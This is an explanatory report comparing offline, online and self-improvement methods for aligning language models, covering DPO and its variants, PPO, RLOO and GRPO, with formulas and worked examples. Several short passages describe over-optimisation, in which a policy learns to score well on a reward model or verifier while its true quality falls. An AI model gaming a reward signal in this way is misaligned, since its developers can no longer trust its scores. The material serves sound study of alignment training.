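# Online, offline and self-improvement methods for aligning language models: how they differ in cost, data needs and performance

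## What are the three families of alignment methods?

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of mostly web text, which does not teach it to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush's name, then runs on about the governor of Florida, money for faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that model further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

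Alignment methods train a model further so that it behaves as its makers want. They fall roughly into three families, which use mostly the same components. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of responses and judgements collected before training. Online methods have the model produce new responses during training and use an outside signal to score them. Self-improvement methods have the model supply the judgements as well as the responses.

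### A language model as a policy

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a response $y$. The model generates a response one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

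$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response in order. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as a separate action, which is useful for long chains of reasoning. Training on human preferences more commonly treats the whole response as one action, with one reward at the end. Either way, training moves probability from some responses to others, and the methods differ in how they determine which responses become more likely.

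Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. People write good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in them given the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a set of about 13,000 prompts with written responses, built with the help of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. SFT data contains one acceptable answer per prompt and no bad ones, so it carries no information about which mistakes matter. SFT usually comes first, and the resulting model is the starting policy for preference training. A frozen copy often serves as the reference model, which later training uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

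### Preferences, reward models and verifiers

People can often pick the better of two responses more easily than they can write a good one. This is why many methods use preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues collected many pairs at once by having labellers rank between four and nine responses, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Their comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so any method that learns from such data has to allow for noise.

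Most methods do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

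The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 between the rewards gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the rewards so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

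The formula is convenient but describes people poorly in places. It allows only one reward per response, so two labellers with settled but opposite tastes look like one labeller who is unsure. It also implies that mistakes vanish once the gap in reward is wide enough, but people misclick even on easy cases. Christiano, Leike and colleagues corrected for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

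A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden reward. The usual recipe takes the SFT model, swaps its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters until the chosen responses score above the rejected ones. The loss for each pair, the quantity that this training pushes down, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_\phi(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

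where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These predicted the preferences of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves, and it still leaves the reward model wrong on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

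Some tasks don't require estimating human preferences because a program, called a verifier, can check the answer. The *Tulu 3* report (2024) describes a verifier for school mathematics that extracts the last number in a response and compares it with the known solution. Other functions test whether a response obeys a stated constraint. A correct response earns 10 points and any other response earns 0. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a dedicated toolkit to match answers because the same correct answer can appear as 0.5 or 1/2. They also excluded problems that ask for a proof, which answer matching cannot check. Verifiers avoid the cost of preference labels but work only on prompts that come with a checkable answer or constraint.

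### The objective that most methods share

Raising the reward is only half of what these methods try to do. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as follows:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own responses across all the training prompts. If a verifier assigns the reward, the rest of the formula stays the same.

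The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. It uses the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely produce.

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it move farther away to increase reward.

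The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want. A reward model is accurate on responses like those it was trained on. If the policy moves far enough from them, it will find responses that score well but read badly. This is over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps rising while true quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Verifiers do not remove the problem, although their checks are not open to dispute in the way a reward model's scores are. In most of the *Tulu 3* experiments, policies that had moved further from their starting point had lower average scores across the whole set of benchmarks.

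The objective has an exact solution, and it makes the role of $\beta$ concrete. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the ideal policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting. A response that the reference model almost never produces needs a very high reward to become likely, so the starting model matters a great deal.

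Nobody can apply this solution directly, because turning the products into probabilities requires summing over every possible response. The families are largely different ways to avoid that sum. RL methods sample responses and update the policy to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known offline method, rearranges the solution into a loss that needs only preference pairs.

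### Two questions that define the families

The three families of alignment methods differ in whether the responses are fixed before training or generated by the policy during it, and in whether the judgement of those responses comes from outside or from the model being trained.

- An **offline method** trains on responses and judgements that both existed before training started. The responses may come from an earlier copy of the policy, from a different model or from people.
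- An **online method** samples responses from the current policy as training goes on, and an outside signal scores them.
- A **self-improvement method** has the model produce the responses and also the judgements from which it learns.

"Outside" covers a human labeller, a verifier, another language model and a reward model. The reward model often starts as a copy of the policy, but it counts as outside because its parameters normally stay frozen while the policy changes. Two questions with two answers each give four combinations, but the fourth, in which a model judges a fixed set of other people's responses, has no family of its own.

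This three-way division is a working convention that no single paper founded. The terms "offline" and "online" come from reinforcement learning, where offline means learning from a fixed dataset and online means learning through continued contact with an environment. Hugging Face's *TRL*, a widely used library for this kind of training, has headings for online and offline methods but none for self-improvement. The meaning of "self-improvement" also varies. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any training loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even one with an external verifier or reward model, which would include much of what this report calls online. The report's narrower definition has the advantage of isolating the case in which no outside judge can correct the model.

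### One email, three ways

An ordinary request to a language model is "Summarise this email in two sentences." Summarisation made up about 4% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues analysed. In this example, a supplier writes that a customs delay has moved a delivery from 3 June to 10 June and that they need a reply by Friday.

In an **offline** method, an SFT model generates two summaries of this email weeks before training. Summary A gives the new date and the Friday deadline. Summary B reads more smoothly but omits the deadline. A labeller chooses A, and the prompt, both summaries and the choice are stored in a dataset. When training reaches this record, it computes the probability of each summary under the policy and the reference model, then adjusts the policy to make A more probable relative to B. The policy never generates a summary itself. If it tends to invent a reason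 for the delay, and neither A nor B contains that error, this record does not correct it.

**Online.** The dataset holds only the email and the request. During training, the current policy generates, say, four summaries, and a reward model scores them 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.4. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common online method, compares each score with the group's average, here 0.9. The update makes the first summary much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the third alone. A KL penalty limits the total movement. The policy will have changed by the next time this email comes up, so it will generate new summaries for the reward model to score. If a summary invents a reason for the delay, that summary now gets scored, though whether it loses points depends on the reward model. A verifier would be of little use with this prompt because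 it could count the sentences but not check whether they contained the right facts.

**Self-improvement.** *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a model marks its own outputs. For the email, the model would write four summaries, then mark each one three times, following instructions that award up to five points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. Each summary's score is the average of its three marks. The best and worst summaries become a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on the pairs from thousands of prompts. The updated model then repeats the cycle, so any improvement in its marking can improve the next round of training data, which a frozen reward model does not allow. However, a model that overlooks the Friday deadline when it writes may also overlook it when it marks, in which case summary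 B wins.

The loop also needs human data to start. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 grading examples, selected because their scores agreed with human rankings.

### How the families arose

The online family came first. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, fitted a reward function to their choices with the Bradley-Terry model, and trained agents against it. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They used older RL algorithms, but proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was published the same year and limits the size of each update, became the standard choice after researchers began applying the approach to language models in 2019. By 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had used this reinforcement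 learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, and labellers preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, used nearly the same recipe. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO, the central method of the offline family, in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that it produced no notable models until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Self-rewarding models followed in 2024. Late that year *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a practice that earlier work had tried only on mathematics. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek made the practice famous with its reasoning model R1, which drew the field's attention back to online training.

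## How do offline methods work, and what data do they need?

Most offline methods are variations on DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the standard KL-penalised objective. The derivation explains why the chosen responses often become less likely during training, which is DPO's best-known fault.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy, this time with its normalising constant $Z(x)$ written out:

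$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum over every possible response that nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. They started from a policy and worked out the reward for which that policy would be ideal. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

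$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The fraction compares how likely a response is under the policy and under the reference model. Its logarithm is the response's log-ratio. Apart from the last term, the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio.

The last term still contains the impossible sum, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Substituting the current policy for the ideal one gives the probability that a labeller makes the recorded choice, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

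$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with scaled log-ratios in place of the scores. Computing it takes four probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Under mild assumptions, Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function has a policy whose scaled log-ratios match it, up to a constant for each prompt that does not affect preferences.

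The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight is therefore small for pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin, and largest for pairs it orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

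### A worked example

In the supplier's email example, summary A is chosen, summary B is rejected and $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for A and −1 for B. A is now 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and B is about a third as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55.

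Suppose instead that the log-ratios are −2 and −5. A is now about a seventh as likely as it was at the start, and B is less than a hundredth as likely. The margin is still 0.3, so the loss still falls to 0.55, even though the policy has become less likely to produce the summary the labeller chose.

### Where the lost probability goes

A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so if A and B both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. The loss on this pair does not determine which ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) shows the danger in a minimal example with three possible responses and a dataset of one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

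| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy that PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ and the reference model gives them equal probability. If the policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is minimised whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is. A policy that produces a third response, $y_3$, 90% of the time and $y_1$ otherwise therefore has the same loss as one that always produces $y_1$, even though $y_3$ appears nowhere in the data. PPO, the online method that optimises the full objective, cannot arrive at such a policy, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and the reference model gives $y_3$ zero probability.

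The example is extreme, since a real language model gives every response some probability. The argument also concerns policies that the loss permits but that training may never reach. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though the data did not cover it. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO samples such responses during training, so the KL penalty applies to them.

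The effect is common in language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that discuss it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When they trained the small open model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" gained it.

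The cause is how a language model chooses its next token. It compares an internal vector, which represents the text so far, with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected one's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other cancels what they share, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two responses in a pair were, and training on pairs with high scores lowered the chosen response's probability the most.

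This shift of probability away from preferred responses can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented the fall. Mathematics is also vulnerable, according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), because few responses to a problem are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct response will probably go to a wrong one.

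### Fixes for falling likelihood

The most direct way to keep the chosen response likely is to add an SFT term to the loss. Razin and colleagues found this less effective than filtering the data. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a different term for the same purpose. *SLIME* (2026) combines a term that keeps the chosen response likely, another that stops the rejected response's probability from falling to zero, and a margin between the two responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the objective without changing the preference pairs.

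*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) proposed N-DPO, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The policy can still move probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, but it is penalised for moving it to responses outside the pair. The penalty uses per-token averages because the probability of a whole response shrinks exponentially with its length.

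The comparison used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled preferences, and started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate was 21.7% with DPO, 25.0% with N-DPO and 4.1% with DPO plus an SFT term. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, DPO lowered the model's average by 3.3 points and N-DPO raised it by 3.0. On a Mistral model, though, DPO with an SFT term preserved knowledge and reasoning better than any other method. Keeping the chosen responses likely can evidently reduce the improvement from preference training.

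Im and colleagues also suggest why DPO often works even though the probabilities fall. In their Llama model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest single-token drop in a response was typically about 10. A few unlikely tokens account for much of the drop, and the rest of the response remains about as probable as before.

### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

The main alternatives to DPO alter the loss, the data format or the role of the reference model.

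| Method | Data | Reference model | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios |
| KTO | Single responses rated good or bad | Yes | Judges each response on its own |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Combines SFT and preference training |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Uses average log-probability per token and a target margin |

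**IPO** (identity preference optimization) addresses overfitting. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty. Typical datasets can create this problem because they record only one choice per pair. If 80% of people would choose A, the recorded choice will probably be A, and the data will then show A always winning. RLHF is less exposed because in practice its reward model underfits such data, which keeps the reward differences finite.

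The IPO loss, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it, is a squared error:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ serves the same role as $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, and the loss rises as the gap grows above that, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling.

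*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a drawback of the fixed target. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 8 higher than for the chosen one, it is still 3 higher under a policy with zero IPO loss. IPO also does not prevent the chosen response's likelihood from falling. Log-ratios of +2 and −1 give the same IPO loss as −2 and −5, because the gap is 3 in both cases. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they used IPO.

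**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs. It learns from single responses marked good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users leave in a chat product. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Writing $r$ for a response's log-ratio, the loss is

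$$\lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) \text{ for a good response}, \qquad \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big) \text{ for a bad one}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The training code estimates this divergence by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. If the policy makes a good response more likely through a crude change that also moves it far from the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves.

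The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting good responses 10 to 15 times as heavily as bad ones when a dataset has one good response for every ten bad ones. When they discarded 90% of the good responses in a dataset, a Llama 7B model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. Developers can also convert other data to good and bad ratings by splitting each pair into a good and a bad example or by setting a cut-off on numerical scores.

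KTO can beat DPO even when both use the same preferences. In one test on UltraFeedback, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. One explanation is that KTO nearly ignores examples with very high or very low log-ratios. This protects it from mislabelled data, but may also cause it to skip examples that are hard but correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can still make both good and bad responses less likely if the learning rate is too high.

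**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) does SFT and preference training in one stage, with no reference model. Its loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) gives it, is

$$-\log p(y_{\text{chosen}}) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_{\text{chosen}})}{1 - p(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \log \frac{p(y_{\text{rejected}})}{1 - p(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

where $p$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities under the policy. The first term is SFT on the chosen response, so ORPO has the most direct fix for falling likelihood built in. The second term compares odds. *ORPO* (2024) explains that a plain ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. ORPO still needs pairs, and in Ethayarajh and colleagues' mathematics test it scored 36.5%, below the 39.0% of SFT alone.

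**SimPO** (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, which reduces the influence of length, and asks the chosen response to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{chosen}}|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{rejected}}|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

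In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show that DPO implicitly sets a different margin for each pair, based on the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses, whereas SimPO applies one margin, $\gamma$, to the whole dataset. Their method, RMiPO, sets a margin for each pair without a reference model. It measures how much more probable each response is with the prompt than without it. If the chosen response gains much more than the rejected one, the pair gets a small margin, and unclear pairs get a large one. Liao and colleagues report better results than DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO on 7B and 8B models.

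### How far a loss pushes

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that the reference model, which holds the policy near its starting point, matters less than how large a gap the loss requires between better and worse responses. They trained Llama 2 7B to rank lists of four responses with a loss that, like SimPO's, uses average log-probabilities. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 new lists, but when it generated text, 96% of its outputs degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the token "textt". Of 17 pretrained models, 14 collapsed in similar ways.

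A shift in the model's internal vectors caused the collapse. The shift was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. It lowered the scores of both enormously but barely changed the difference between them, which is all the loss measures. Adding the shift to an untouched model reproduced the collapse.

DPO avoided this collapse because it sums log-probabilities over the whole response. Li and colleagues estimate that its training signal almost vanishes once the chosen response leads by about 0.3 per token, compared with 2.4 for SimPO and 42 for the ranking loss that collapsed. Adding a reference model to that ranking loss did not help. An SFT term, DPO-Positive and N-DPO reduced the number of visibly broken outputs, but the displaced probability still piled up on a single token. Penalising the shift in probability directly prevented this.

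Most of these runs started from pretrained models with no SFT. SimPO's official setup starts from an SFT model, and at first a reward model preferred the SimPO model's responses to the SFT model's on 63% of prompts. After three times as much training, it preferred them on only 34%. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs does not reveal this decline. Across 17 runs, the models that ranked pairs most accurately tended to write the worst responses, so a team that uses an offline method should also check samples of the model's own writing.

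### What makes a preference dataset good

An offline dataset should resemble what the policy writes, because training directly corrects only the responses in the dataset. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model generates both responses in each pair. If another model wrote the responses, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen ones and using the result as the reference model. Xu and colleagues confirmed on a dataset of safety preferences that DPO performs better when the data is closer to the model's own outputs. But two responses from the same model may be nearly alike, and Razin and colleagues found such pairs the most harmful.

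The two responses should also differ in quality. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) claim that the chosen one does not have to be very good, because a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if it could write better ones itself.

The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference within each pair and went far beyond any number of headings in the data. This is also a warning, because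 the model trained to prefer more headings turned nearly every word into one.

The larger test started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The original Tülu 3 recipe uses responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and scores from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts and built three datasets with responses from small models in two families, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. In each dataset, one model wrote all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in its family wrote the rejected ones, without a judge.

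| Training data for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 preferences | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The best of the three cheap datasets matched the expensive one, and the same pairing of Qwen models also worked on OLMo 2 7B. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, so model size was a good substitute for a judge. The result shows that the responses need not come from the policy, as long as the contrast between them is informative. Strong data may still be necessary, because the SFT model had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o responses.

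To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly when they were much worse than those of the model being trained, and improving them beyond that model's level added little.

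Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B version. During training on these pairs, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because DPO then trains the policy away from good behaviour.

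## How do online methods work, and what can go wrong?

Online training can correct the policy's current mistakes, but only if the outside signal catches them. If the signal rewards a mistake, training makes it more common, and the policy can end up passing nearly every check while getting almost every answer wrong.

### The training loop

Online methods repeat the same steps many times:

1. Sample one or more responses from the current policy for each prompt in a batch.
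2. Score each response with the outside signal.
3. Subtract the score that the policy could expect on that prompt. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. Make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does this in the simplest way. For each response, it changes the parameters in proportion to

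$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that most quickly makes the response more likely. $R$ is the score, usually with the KL penalty already subtracted, and the baseline $b$ is the expected score. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, but a good one makes individual updates much less noisy. Suppose all scores fall between 7 and 9. With no baseline, every sampled response becomes more likely, even a bad one, and the policy comes to favor good responses only after many samples. With a baseline of 8, an update on any response that scores below 8 makes that response less likely.

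PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate this baseline.

### PPO and its value model

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. This prediction serves as a baseline at every token. If the predicted reward for an email summary rises from 0.8 to 1.3 when the summary mentions the Friday deadline, the tokens that mention it get an advantage of about 0.5 in the simplest form of the estimate.

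PPO also limits how far each batch can move the policy. It usually makes several updates on the same batch, so the policy drifts away from the copy that wrote the responses. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under that copy, and let $A_t$ be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

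The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the limit is 0.08. When an update moves a probability the wrong way, such as by making a good token less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training still pushes the probability back.

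Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the clip, which limits each update, on seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The separate KL penalty limits how far the model moves over the whole of training.

Language models may not need this much protection against large updates. In experiments on summarisation and dialogue, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024, *Back to Basics*) found that PPO's clip took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. A plain policy-gradient method beat PPO's win rates by 3.2% to 20.3%. They argue that a fine-tuned language model's updates are rarely wild because it already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens,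 whereas a robot controller starts from random behaviour. *Back to Basics* also points out that PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model has difficulty learning an accurate prediction for every token, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response.

### Replacing the value model with a group

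RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) drops the value model and samples several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average score of the others. The four email summaries in the earlier example scored 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.4. The last three average 0.53, so the first summary's advantage is 2.0 − 0.53 = 1.47. As Lambert explains, leaving out a response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

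GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group instead. For the first summary this gives 1.1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two results always differ by the same factor, here three quarters, and the learning rate can absorb it. The real change is that GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

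$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question eight times, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8 = 0.43$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

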